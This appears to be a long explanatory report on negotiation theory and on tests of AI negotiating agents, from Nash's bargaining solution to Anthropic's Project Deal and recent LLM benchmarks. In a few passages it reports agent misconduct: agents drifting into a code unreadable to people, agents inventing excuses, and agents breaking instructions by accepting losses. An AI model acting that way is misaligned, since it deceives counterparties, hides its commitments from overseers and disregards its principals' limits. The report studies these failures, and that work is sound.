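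The disagreement point is what each side has if they fail to agree. For example, the buyer might have a quote of $10,000 from another firm, and the supplier might have another customer who would pay $8,000. A side with a better fallback is less willing to accept poor terms.

A deal is Pareto efficient if no change would make one side better off without making the other worse off. When only the price is at stake, every price in the zone meets this test, so the agents cannot use efficiency to choose among them. The test also applies only to the parties to the deal, so two suppliers' agents could pass it by agreeing to overcharge their customers.

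### Nash's solution and Rubinstein's offers

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains:

(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂)

Here u is what the deal is worth to each side, and d is what that side gets at the disagreement point. For the parts order, the product is (10,000 − p)(p − 8,000), where p is the price, and it is largest when p is $9,000. If another firm then offers the buyer the same parts for $9,400, the buyer's reservation value falls to $9,400 and Nash's solution drops to $8,700.

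Nash derived the formula from four requirements. The deal must be Pareto efficient, and it must treat the sides alike if their positions are alike. It must not depend on the units either side uses to measure value. Removing a deal that the rule would not have chosen must not change the result. If any mixture of possible deals is also a possible deal, only the product rule meets all four requirements.

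Nash's formula identifies a deal but not a way of reaching it. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a procedure in which two agents take turns making offers and each refusal delays the deal. Let δ be the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one delay. The proposer has to give the other agent only as much as that agent could get by refusing and making the next offer. If the proposer's share is x, the other agent could also get x one round later, which is worth δx now. So 1 − x = δx, and the proposer gets 1/(1 + δ).

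If a deal keeps 90% of its value after each delay, the proposer gets 53%. As delays become shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches the equal division that Nash's formula gives. The split changes much more if one side is less patient. The proposer's share is then (1 − δᵣ)/(1 − δₚδᵣ), where δₚ and δᵣ are the fractions of a deal's value that the proposer and the agent receiving the offer keep after each delay. If the buyer is running out of parts and has a δ of 0.90, while the supplier has 0.95, the supplier gets 69% of the gains when it makes the first offer and 66% when the buyer does.

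In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the more patient side gets a better deal. This fits a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, cited by Bergemann and colleagues, in which more patient buyers got lower prices. But Rubinstein's original model assumes that each side knows what the other stands to gain and how patient it is, so the agents agree on the first offer. Much real haggling happens because the two sides don't know these things.

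### Trading delivery for payment

A deal over several issues can be much better or worse for both sides at once. Suppose that, on a later order, the supplier can deliver between one and eleven days from now and payment can fall due up to 60 days after delivery. The buyer wants early delivery and late payment, while the supplier wants the opposite. The buyer gives delivery a weight of 70 and payment a weight of 30, and the supplier's weights are the reverse. Each side's score for an issue rises evenly as the terms move in its favour.

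| Deal | Buyer's points | Supplier's points |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver in six days, pay after 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Deliver tomorrow, pay on delivery | 70 | 70 |

The agents do better if each gives way on the issue that matters less to it. Splitting both issues evenly looks fair but wastes 40 of the 140 points available. The trade is also Nash's solution if both agents get zero when they fail to agree.

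Now suppose each agent wrongly assumes the other has the same weights as itself. The buyer's agent values fast delivery at 70 and thinks the supplier would lose 70 by agreeing to it, so every point it gains seems to come from the supplier. It expects the better deal to give the supplier only 30. The supplier's agent likewise thinks the deal would leave the buyer with only 30, so each would consider it greedy to propose the deal that is best for both. If they both want to be fair, they split the issues and settle for 50 each.

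People make this mistake too. Bergemann and colleagues cite research on the fixed-pie assumption, in which negotiators believe their interests are directly opposed and overlook trades that would help both. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built a similar test with weights of two to one, in which an even split achieves 75% of the possible value. When two Llama models negotiated freely and reached a deal, they averaged almost exactly 75%.

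### Who should concede next

The monotonic concession protocol is a set of rules for moving from opening demands to a deal. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes the two-agent version that Rosenschein and Zlotkin used. In every round, both agents make a proposal at the same time. After the first round, each must either repeat its last proposal or offer something better for its counterpart. They have a deal when one agent rates the other's proposal at least as highly as its own. If both repeat their last proposals in the same round, the talks fail.

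These rules don't say who should move. The economist Frederik Zeuthen had suggested comparing how willing each side is to risk a breakdown:

risk = (value of own proposal − value of counterpart's proposal) / value of own proposal

The values are measured from the disagreement point, which counts as zero. The agent with the lower risk value concedes enough to make the other concede next. If the risk values are equal, both agents concede. The table applies this rule to the two-issue order. The brackets show each proposal's points for the buyer, then the supplier.

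| Round | Buyer's proposal | Supplier's proposal | Buyer's risk | Supplier's risk | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tomorrow, pay after 42 days (91, 21) | Six days, pay on delivery (35, 85) | 0.62 | 0.75 | Buyer |
| 2 | Tomorrow, pay after 24 days (82, 42) | Six days, pay on delivery (35, 85) | 0.57 | 0.51 | Supplier |
| 3 | Tomorrow, pay after 24 days (82, 42) | Three days, pay on delivery (56, 76) | 0.32 | 0.45 | Buyer |
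| 4 | Tomorrow, pay on delivery (70, 70) | Three days, pay on delivery (56, 76) | 0.20 | 0.08 | Supplier |
| 5 | Tomorrow, pay on delivery (70, 70) | Tomorrow, pay on delivery (70, 70) | – | – | Deal |

John Harsanyi, another economist, later explained why the formula makes sense. In the first round, the buyer's agent could accept 35 points for certain or hold out for 91 and risk getting nothing. Holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of refusal is below 62%, the buyer's risk value. The agent that can tolerate less risk should give way.

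The rule also leads to Nash's solution. The buyer's risk is lower exactly when the buyer's proposal has the lower product of the two agents' points. In the first round, the product is 1,911 for the buyer's proposal and 2,975 for the supplier's, so the buyer moves. Since the agent whose proposal has the lower product always has to raise it, the agents end up at the deal with the highest product, which is 4,900 here.

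An agent can sometimes gain by breaking Zeuthen's rule near the end of a negotiation. If both agents have equal risk values and one step remains, each would prefer to let the other concede, but if neither does, they lose the deal. Agents can avoid a predictable standoff by choosing at random whether to concede, though the talks will then sometimes fail.

In Rosenschein and Zlotkin's simpler alternative, the one-step protocol, each agent submits one proposal. The proposal with the higher product of the agents' utilities wins, and a coin toss settles ties. An agent does best by proposing the deal it prefers among those with the highest product. Endriss calls this stable and efficient, but studies the slower protocol because it is closer to how people negotiate.

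Adding a third party causes new problems. Endriss describes three agents in a circle, each holding its second-favourite item while its left-hand neighbour holds its favourite. No two of them would both accept a swap, but a three-way exchange gives everyone their favourite. It is also less clear what counts as a concession to a group. If an agent has to please only one of its counterparts with each concession, it can alternate between two proposals forever.

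### Learning priorities from offers

To apply Zeuthen's rule, an agent has to know what each proposal is worth to its counterpart. The counterpart may not reveal this, but its offers give clues. In the table above, the supplier's agent moved the delivery date twice but always asked for payment on delivery, so the buyer's agent could infer that the supplier cares more about payment terms than the delivery date. This is called opponent modelling, and it uses the same kind of reasoning that agents use to infer goals in general.

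One simple method starts with equal weights of 0.5 and adds 0.1 to an issue's weight whenever the counterpart leaves that issue unchanged between offers. If the supplier's agent keeps payment unchanged six times while changing the delivery date each time, the weights become 1.1 and 0.5. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.69 for payment and 0.31 for delivery, close to the true values. A different increment would have given a different estimate, so the order of the issues is more reliable than the exact weights. An agent can also use Bayes' rule to compare possible sets of weights, but it then needs assumptions about how the counterpart makes concessions.

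Even a completely selfish agent benefits from a good model of the other side's preferences. The buyer gets 70 points either from fast delivery with immediate payment or from winning 70% of each issue. The supplier gets 70 points from the first deal but only 30 from the second. A buyer's agent that knows this can offer the first deal, which the supplier is much more likely to accept, without giving up any points.

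Holding firm can also be a bluff. A supplier's agent that knows the buyer's agent is counting unchanged terms may refuse to move on a term it hardly cares about, then demand a large concession for giving way.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition has tested such methods since 2010 by pitting agents against opponents whose preferences and strategies they don't know. Baarslag and colleagues (2013) found in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* that the most adaptive agents in the 2011 contest did well against a wide range of opponents but did not necessarily win. The winner, HardHeaded, modelled its opponents' preferences but conceded little until close to the deadline. To bargain well, an agent therefore has to decide how much to concede and when, as well as learn what the other side wants.

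Tough bargaining worked against that particular group of opponents, some of which conceded. Bergemann and colleagues describe a similar result with people, in which agents trained on eBay records outperformed human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. However, two agents that each wait for the other to concede may run out of time.

### Bargaining with reasons

The methods described so far treat each side's preferences as fixed. In argumentation-based negotiation, agents also exchange reasons for their demands, and may change their goals in response. *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing* (Parsons, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes an agent that needs a nail to hang a picture. Another agent has a nail but wants it for hanging a mirror. The first agent explains how to hang the mirror with a screw instead, so the second no longer needs the nail.

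Suppose the buyer's agent insists on delivery tomorrow and the supplier's agent refuses because the truck leaves on Thursday. If they only trade offers about the date, they might settle on a costly flight or reach no deal. If the buyer's agent explains that the factory needs 20 parts for a test tomorrow, the supplier's agent can send those by courier and the other 380 by truck. An agent that can adjust only the date and the payment terms cannot find this deal, because it involves splitting the shipment.

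Giving reasons can also correct a false belief. If the buyer refuses to pay on delivery and explains that an earlier batch was faulty, the supplier's agent might offer an inspection and get its money sooner.

To use a reason, an agent has to understand it, decide whether to believe it, and work out what it changes. This is harder than comparing two numbers. The formal languages of the 1990s also limited which reasons agents could express. Like answers to questions, reasons can be false or help the other side charge more.

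### When it pays to misstate preferences

A rule that chooses the best deal from the agents' stated preferences gives them a reason to lie. Suppose software asks both sides for their weights in the two-issue order and applies Nash's formula to the answers. If both are honest, each gets 70 points. But the buyer's agent could claim a weight of 40 for delivery and 60 for payment. The software would then calculate that fast delivery gives the buyer too little, and add ten days' credit to compensate. The buyer's true score would rise to 75 and the supplier's would fall to 58. The supplier's agent can also lie to shift the deal in its favor.

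| | Supplier's agent is honest | Supplier's agent misstates its weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent is honest** | Buyer 70, supplier 70 | Buyer 58, supplier 75 |
| **Buyer's agent misstates its weights** | Buyer 75, supplier 58 | Buyer 30, supplier 30 |

Each agent does best when it is the only one that lies. If both lie, the buyer appears to care most about payment and the supplier about delivery, so the software gives each side the issue that matters less to it. Each gets 30 points, much less than if they had split everything equally.

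Rules also need enforcement. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that A2A carries offers between agents without checking whether the negotiation is fair or efficient. They propose writing bargaining rules into the message format and having a program between the agents reject any message that breaks them, such as an offer made after the deadline. In an auction, each bidder would first send a scrambled version of its bid and later reveal the bid itself, so that nobody could change a bid after seeing the others.

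Such a program can enforce the procedure, but it can't make an agent choose the best strategy. In Albayaydh and Zhao's sealed-bid auction, the best strategy was to bid one's true value. One Llama model did so in all 30 trials, and another did so in only one.

### Why some good deals fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that bargaining rules for one buyer and one seller generally can't make honesty in each side's interest without sacrificing some worthwhile deals. Their theorem covers the sale of a single indivisible object. Each side cares only about its expected gain and knows its own valuation but not the other's. The two valuations are independent, each could fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap.

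Under these conditions, no bargaining rule can meet all of the following demands:

- Each side does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its valuation.
- Nobody outside the deal puts in money.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The theorem applies to informal haggling too. If two agents settle into strategies that neither wants to change, a mediator could ask each for its true valuation, carry out the agents' strategies for them, and reach the same result. So if haggling could capture every gain, a procedure based on honest reports could as well, which the theorem shows is impossible.

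For an example, suppose the supplier's cost of providing a rush delivery and its value to the buyer are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $4,000. In a double auction, both agents name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Each agent has a reason to shade its price, and in the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, they name these amounts:

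- Supplier's price = ⅔ × cost + $1,000
- Buyer's price = ⅔ × value + $333

If the delivery costs the supplier $1,600 and is worth $2,400 to the buyer, the supplier's agent asks for $2,067 and the buyer's agent offers $1,933. The offer is below the ask, so they miss a deal that would have created $800 of value. If the delivery is instead worth $3,200 to the buyer, its agent offers $2,467 and they trade at $2,267, halfway between the ask and the offer.

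The agents trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the supplier's cost by at least $1,000, a quarter of the range. This loses about 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these offer the least to gain, so the agents keep 84.375% of the possible gains (Schottmüller, 2023, *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*). Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rule does better in this case. An outsider could make every worthwhile deal possible with a subsidy, but it would have to be as large as the total gains expected from trade.

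The 84% depends on the uniform ranges and on the agents following that equilibrium. The same double auction has other equilibria, some of which realise almost none of the gains. For other distributions of values, even the best rule may do worse than 84%. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best rule always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee holds for every distribution.

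A company that runs a marketplace may also prefer a rule that benefits itself. In the uniform example, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a profit-maximising broker would allow a trade only when the buyer's value exceeded the supplier's cost by at least $2,000. Half of the possible gains from trade would be lost.

Some markets avoid the problem because they don't meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose a seller values an object at either $1 or $4 and a buyer values it at either $0 or $3, with nothing in between. A fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile sale, and neither side has a reason to lie. Competition also reduces the loss. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) shows that in markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the loss shrinks at least as fast as one over the square of the number on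 each side. Having ten times as many traders on each side cuts the upper limit on the loss to about a hundredth.

Schottmüller shows that agents can also realise more of the gains from trade when they know less about their own valuations. In the uniform example, suppose the buyer's agent learns only whether the delivery is worth more than a third of the maximum, and the supplier's agent learns only whether it costs less than two-thirds. If both conditions hold, they trade at half the maximum. This realises 88.9% of the possible gains, compared with 75% for the same fixed price when each agent knows its exact valuation. The agents make some deals they would have refused if they had known more. In a few of these, the delivery costs more than it is worth, but the gains from the others outweigh those losses. A company could give its agent only this rough information, although it would be tempted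 to tell the agent more whenever a deal looked bad.

### Different standards of fairness

Two honest agents that know each other's preferences can still fail to agree if they have different ideas of a fair deal. This problem doesn't arise in the two-issue order, because the deal worth 70 to each side has the highest total, the highest product and the best result for the worse-off side. In many negotiations, no single deal is best on all three measures.

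Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study a simple game that could represent a choice between two delivery schedules. Daily deliveries are worth 4 to the buyer and 1 to the supplier, while weekly deliveries are worth 2 to each. If the two sides prepare for different schedules, both get nothing. They could also agree to choose the schedule by tossing a coin. Four well-known standards for judging agreements disagree about which option is best, and daily deliveries, weekly deliveries and the coin toss are each favored by at least one of them.

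| Standard | Aim | Choice | Average value to buyer and supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Highest total | Daily | 4 and 1 |
| Egalitarian | Best result for the worse-off side | Weekly | 2 and 2 |
| Nash | Highest product of gains | Coin toss | 3 and 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Each side gets the same share of its best possible gain | Coin toss | 3 and 1.5 |

The utilitarian and egalitarian standards also require the sides to measure value on a common scale. A point may be worth $10 to the buyer and $1,000 to the supplier, so agents that use these standards can disagree about the scale as well.

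Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. The agents usually cooperated in games with only one obvious way to do so. In games like the delivery example, they did slightly worse when both had trained on the same standard and much worse when their standards differed. In one game, some agents treated a partner's different standard as cheating and punished it.

One remedy is to give an agent several standards it can accept. When its counterpart does something unexpected, the agent first checks whether another reasonable standard would explain it. If so, the agent chooses again from its own list. It punishes the counterpart only if no standard fits. In tests, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

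This flexibility makes an agent easier to exploit. If the buyer's agent accepts either daily or weekly deliveries and the supplier's agent accepts only weekly ones, they will settle on weekly deliveries. A stubborn agent gets its way against a flexible one, but two stubborn agents with different standards get nothing. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which principles to use. The companies could also agree on a standard before their agents start, much as Rosenschein and Zlotkin's engineers would, although each would have a reason to argue for the standard that favours it.

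## Letting agents negotiate in ordinary language

Bargaining rules work on issues that somebody listed in advance. If a form has fields only for price, delivery date and payment, the supplier's agent cannot use it to offer a loan of parts from another depot or a discount for returning the crates. Advocates of free negotiation want agents to find such terms by talking. In ordinary language, an agent can explain a need, ask about a problem and suggest a trade nobody planned for. It can do this with an agent it has never dealt with, since neither has to adopt the other's format first.

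Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart already uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. An agent called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Many of these deals are too small to be worth a human negotiator's time, so without agents they would often not be negotiated.

### From dividing items to playing Diplomacy

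In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), researchers trained neural networks to negotiate in English over how to divide a set of items. The networks first learned to imitate negotiations between people. But a network trained only to imitate produces the message a person would probably send next, even when a different message would get it a better deal. The agents did much better when the researchers also trained them to maximise the value of the items they received and had them choose messages to serve that goal.

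When both agents were trained for results and kept learning from their conversations with each other, their messages drifted away from English, because the reward depended on the items each agent got and not on whether a person could read the messages. To avoid this, the researchers let only one agent learn and kept the other fixed as an imitator of human speech. If a company's agent bargained in a private code, nobody could check what it had promised.

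In 2022, Meta took a different approach with Cicero, an agent for the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private, form alliances, and then all reveal their moves at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning program. The planner predicted the other players' moves from the conversations and the state of the board, and chose Cicero's moves. It then passed the language model "intents", the moves it planned for Cicero and those it expected from the player Cicero was addressing, and the language model wrote a message to fit them. If the plan was to support a neighbour's attack, for example, the message could offer that support and suggest the attack.

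This kept Cicero's messages consistent with its plans, which a language model alone might not have done. According to Meta, Cicero scored more than twice the average of the human players it met online and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

However, an intent is not a commitment. The planner could change the intent after the next conversation, and players in Diplomacy are free to break their word. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) points out that promises in such games are informal.

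### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 test in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Each employee had a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave, and the answers went into the agent's instructions. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system, with no set bargaining format. The employees could not step in or approve deals, but they exchanged the goods afterwards.

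Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only the deals from one all-Opus version were carried out, and employees did not learn which version that was until they had completed a survey. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, with more than 500 items on offer.

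In some of these deals, the agents made good use of language. One agent wanted a bicycle, and another offered a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75. The buyer's agent argued that the tyres and latch needed work and offered $55, and they settled on $65. Two other agents arranged for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, free of charge. A form with fields for an item and a price would have had no place for the argument about repairs, and probably no way to arrange the day with the dog.

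In one of the mixed markets, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for only $38. The table shows Anthropic's estimates of how much difference the model made.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
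| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | No |

Half of the items sold for $12 or less, so a difference of two or three dollars is large. But the price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may overstate the effect if Opus agents were also better at spotting good opportunities.

The employees hardly seemed to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. An average near the middle of such a scale could hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but the other survey answers also suggest that employees hardly noticed. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could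 easily be due to chance. These employees could compare the results of all four markets. An ordinary customer would see only one result, and would find it even harder to tell that a better agent could have got more.

Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell. These results may not hold in a tougher market, since the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and one told Claude it was important to be thought of as "nice and not a haggler".

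The interviews were short, so the agents had to guess a lot about their principals. One agent judged its principal's taste well but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, because it didn't know he had it. The agents also made things up. One explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. That did no harm in a chat about a dog, but a supplier's agent that invents an excuse for a late delivery could mislead the buyer about when the next one will arrive.

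A low price is also no use if the principal doesn't want the item, yet most tests of negotiating agents measure only the money. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, asked 180 people to compare pairs of negotiations and choose the better one. The paper's combined score covers the buyer's savings, how far the buyer moved the seller from the opening price, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. This score predicted people's choices better than profit alone, at 0.80 compared with 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

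### Supply contracts and the cost of delay

Liang and Xu chose a problem with a known solution, whereas nobody could calculate the best possible result in Project Deal. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller considers each equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and can add messages in ordinary language. If they have not agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing.

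Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays the best strategy given its beliefs and the other side's strategy, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as offers arrive. When the seller opens, it makes an offer that a buyer expecting high demand will accept and one expecting low demand will reject. The seller learns from the response which kind of buyer it faces, so they agree by the second round. When the buyer opens, they agree in the first round.

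The table compares this benchmark with 2,160 negotiations in which nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of themselves.

| | Language-model agents | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible gains, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the possible gains, counting delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

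The agents found good contracts but took too long. Sellers that made the first offer usually proposed about 60 units, halfway between the two levels of demand, instead of an offer that would reveal which level the buyer expected. The agents then bargained until they reached a suitable quantity. The strongest models took 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the weakest. Ignoring delay, the strongest captured 98.9% of the gains and the weakest 91.0%, but both groups captured about 65% when delay was counted.

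The 66.2% depends heavily on how quickly deals were assumed to lose value. Liang and Xu told the agents that each round would reduce the value of a deal by 10% to 60%, depending on the side and the test. Two extra rounds therefore left a side with 16% to 81% of the original value. Real agents can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu describe the figure as a stress test rather than an estimate of actual losses. The figure would be more realistic if a manager had to approve every offer, or if the last plane left in an hour.

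Liang and Xu told the agents to reject any contract that would lose them money, but in the weakest group of models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that would lose money for at least one side. The rate was 0.6% in the middle group and zero in the strongest. Nearly all of these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models that do not reason at length before answering. In most of them, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Software could catch this by calculating the expected profit before letting the agent accept.

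The models also divided the gains very differently under the same instructions. When two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargained, the buyer got 91% of the gains, compared with 38% when two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargained. As a seller against other companies' models, Qwen3-Max kept only 27%. A company could therefore lose a lot by using a model that bargains well as a buyer to sell.

Liang and Xu repeated the tests with numerical offers only. This raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini, while results for two of Google's models shifted in the seller's favour. The conversation had evidently influenced who gained, but the main patterns in efficiency and reliability did not depend on it. That is not surprising, because the strongest argument for language is that it lets agents discover new issues, and in this test they had only two numbers to settle and no new issues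 to find.

### What a high deal rate can hide

When two language models bargain with each other, it is hard to tell which of them caused a poor result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this problem by having each model bargain with a program instead. In their test, TERMS-Bench, the program has a hidden reservation value, a level of urgency and a bargaining style. It decides what to offer or accept, and a language model only puts the decision into words. Thirteen models each negotiated a price with the program 1,800 times. In a third of these negotiations, no price would have suited both sides, and the models almost never agreed to a deal.

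The table gives results for the other two-thirds, where a deal was possible. The last column counts a failed negotiation as zero.

| Agent | Reached agreement | Share of gains when it agreed | Average share of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% | 19% |
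| Simple rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 39% | 39% |

Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached agreement more often than any other model but gained much less than Claude Opus 4.6. The simple rule, which cannot understand language, reached agreement as often as Doubao and gained twice as much as GPT-4o-mini. An owner who looked only at the number of deals would see almost no difference between the best agent and the rule.

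All 13 models did worse when the program's messages gave real clues about its style than when they revealed little. The drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and was statistically clear for only nine of the models. According to Zhang and colleagues, the agents conceded too much when messages were friendly and responded badly when messages applied pressure. The effect was smaller in a version based on Amazon products, where the agents also had a public reference price.

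Conceding quickly did not help agents reach more deals. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations in which each of five models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its reservation value and then conceded quickly. It kept 77% of the gains and closed 95.6% of the possible deals. As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded faster than any other model, but got only 24% of the gains and closed 86.4% of the deals, the lowest rate of the five. With so few models, other differences between them might explain part of this.

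When no price could suit both sides, o3 sometimes persuaded its counterpart to accept a loss. GPT-4.1 sold below its reservation value in 11.5% of such negotiations with o3, even though its instructions forbade this. These sales would count as successes if performance were measured only by the number of deals.

### Training agents to hold out or to close

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to negotiate better. The models first learned to imitate selected negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. This roughly doubled their share of the gains in most cases, but usually made them agree less often. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, the 14B model closed 49.3% of the possible deals, down from 97.3%.

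In the second stage, the models practised against GPT-4.1 and earned rewards for good results, a form of reinforcement learning. The 14B seller's deal rate recovered to 99.0%, but the gains from the first stage disappeared. The 8B model's share as a buyer, for example, had risen from 22% to 41% but fell back to 20%.

The reward explains much of this. A model earned its share of the gains if it made a profitable deal and nothing if it walked away or accepted a loss, apart from some points for following the format and bargaining consistently. Walking away from a bad offer therefore looked no better than taking it, while almost any profitable deal looked better than holding out and failing. Bergemann and colleagues suggest penalizing deals worse than the model's reservation value and training against a wider range of opponents. A company that pays its agent's developer for each deal closed would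 create a similar incentive.

### How much depends on the set-up

Free conversation may also look less reliable than it is, because software has to work out afterwards what the agents agreed. Albayaydh and Zhao compared free chat with structured offers in a trade over two issues, running 30 negotiations for each format with each of two Llama models. With the smaller model, free chat appeared to succeed 70% of the time, which rose to 90% after they fixed the software that detected agreements. They then read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements. In one, the agents had settled on a 60–40 split but never used the required word "accept". In the other, they had used the word but not put it on its own line. The true success rate was about 97%, compared with 100% for structured offers, a difference of one negotiation.

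In free chat, both models achieved roughly 75% of the possible value. Structured offers seemed to raise this to about 83% for the larger model but hardly helped the smaller one. The free-chat agents had also received less guidance on how to negotiate, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

Results can change even more with the wording of the prompt. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated a well-known test in which six agents negotiate over a construction project. Each agent has secret scores for the options on five issues. A deal counts if at least five agents, including the two with a veto, get their minimum score.

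The prompts could include up to four kinds of help, such as advice to consider the other agents' preferences or to plan ahead. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65% across the 16 combinations and was highest with no help. Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. Each figure comes from only 20 games, so small differences may be due to chance, but the gap between 5% and 65% is unlikely to be.

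Results also depended on the game. In the basic scenario, Mistral-Small succeeded in 80% of games and GPT-4o mini in 55%. In another scenario with different scores, Mistral-Small never succeeded, while GPT-4o mini again succeeded in 55%. Telling one agent to be greedy raised GPT-4o mini's success rate to 80%, whereas the original study had found that the same instruction lowered GPT-4's from 81% to 57%. A company choosing a negotiating agent therefore can't rely on a published ranking and would have to test the model with its own prompts on the kind of deal the company makes.

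Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found that most of the apparent leaks of secret scores in their runs were formatting errors. The agents were supposed to mark which part of their output was public, and when a model left out the marks, the software showed its private notes to everyone. A real supplier's agent could accidentally reveal its lowest price in the same way.

### Separating binding offers from talk

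Suppose the supplier's agent writes, "We could probably do $9,100 if you took the truck. Other customers pay $9,400." The buyer's agent answers, "$9,100 sounds good." The supplier's agent may have made an offer or only suggested a possible price, and the buyer's agent may have accepted it or only encouraged the other to continue. If the price of steel rises the next morning, the supplier has a reason to say there was no deal, and the buyer has a reason to say there was.

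Bergemann and colleagues give the agents separate tools for talking and for making offers. An agent can say anything with the message tool, but a price counts only if the agent submits it with the offer tool. The counterpart must then accept or reject the offer with a third tool. For the parts order, the supplier's agent could mention $9,100 in a message to see how the buyer's agent reacts, then submit a formal offer of 400 parts for $9,100, by truck on Thursday. The supplier makes no commitment until its agent submits the offer, and there is no deal until the buyer's agent accepts.

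This keeps most of the advantages of conversation. The agents can still explain their needs and discover new issues, and a log of the offers shows what each side agreed to. Software can check an offer against the principal's reservation value before sending it, which is very hard to do when the price appears only in a paragraph of text. The counterpart can also rely on a formal offer because both sides can see it, whereas Cicero's intents, which kept its messages consistent with its own plans, were hidden from the other players.

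The agents still have to fill in the fields correctly. Liang and Xu used formal offers alongside messages and had a language model extract the final terms. In a sample of 276 deals, a second model agreed with the first on every quantity and all but one payment. In that deal, GPT-4o-mini had entered a price per unit in the field for the total payment, and a wider search found four such contracts. In the parts order, the same mistake would record $22.75 for all 400 parts instead of $9,100. A check for implausible totals would catch it, but would not catch a price that leaves out freight when the buyer's agent thinks freight is included.

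New issues are harder to handle because a fixed form has no field for them. If the supplier's agent promises in a message to take back the crates but the formal offer doesn't mention them, the two companies may disagree about whether the promise counts. They could agree beforehand that only the formal offer binds them, but the agents would then need a way to add terms to it. The offer could include a field for additional terms in ordinary language, though this would bring back some of the ambiguity. Reading back each added term before the buyer's agent accepts would reduce the risk of misunderstanding.

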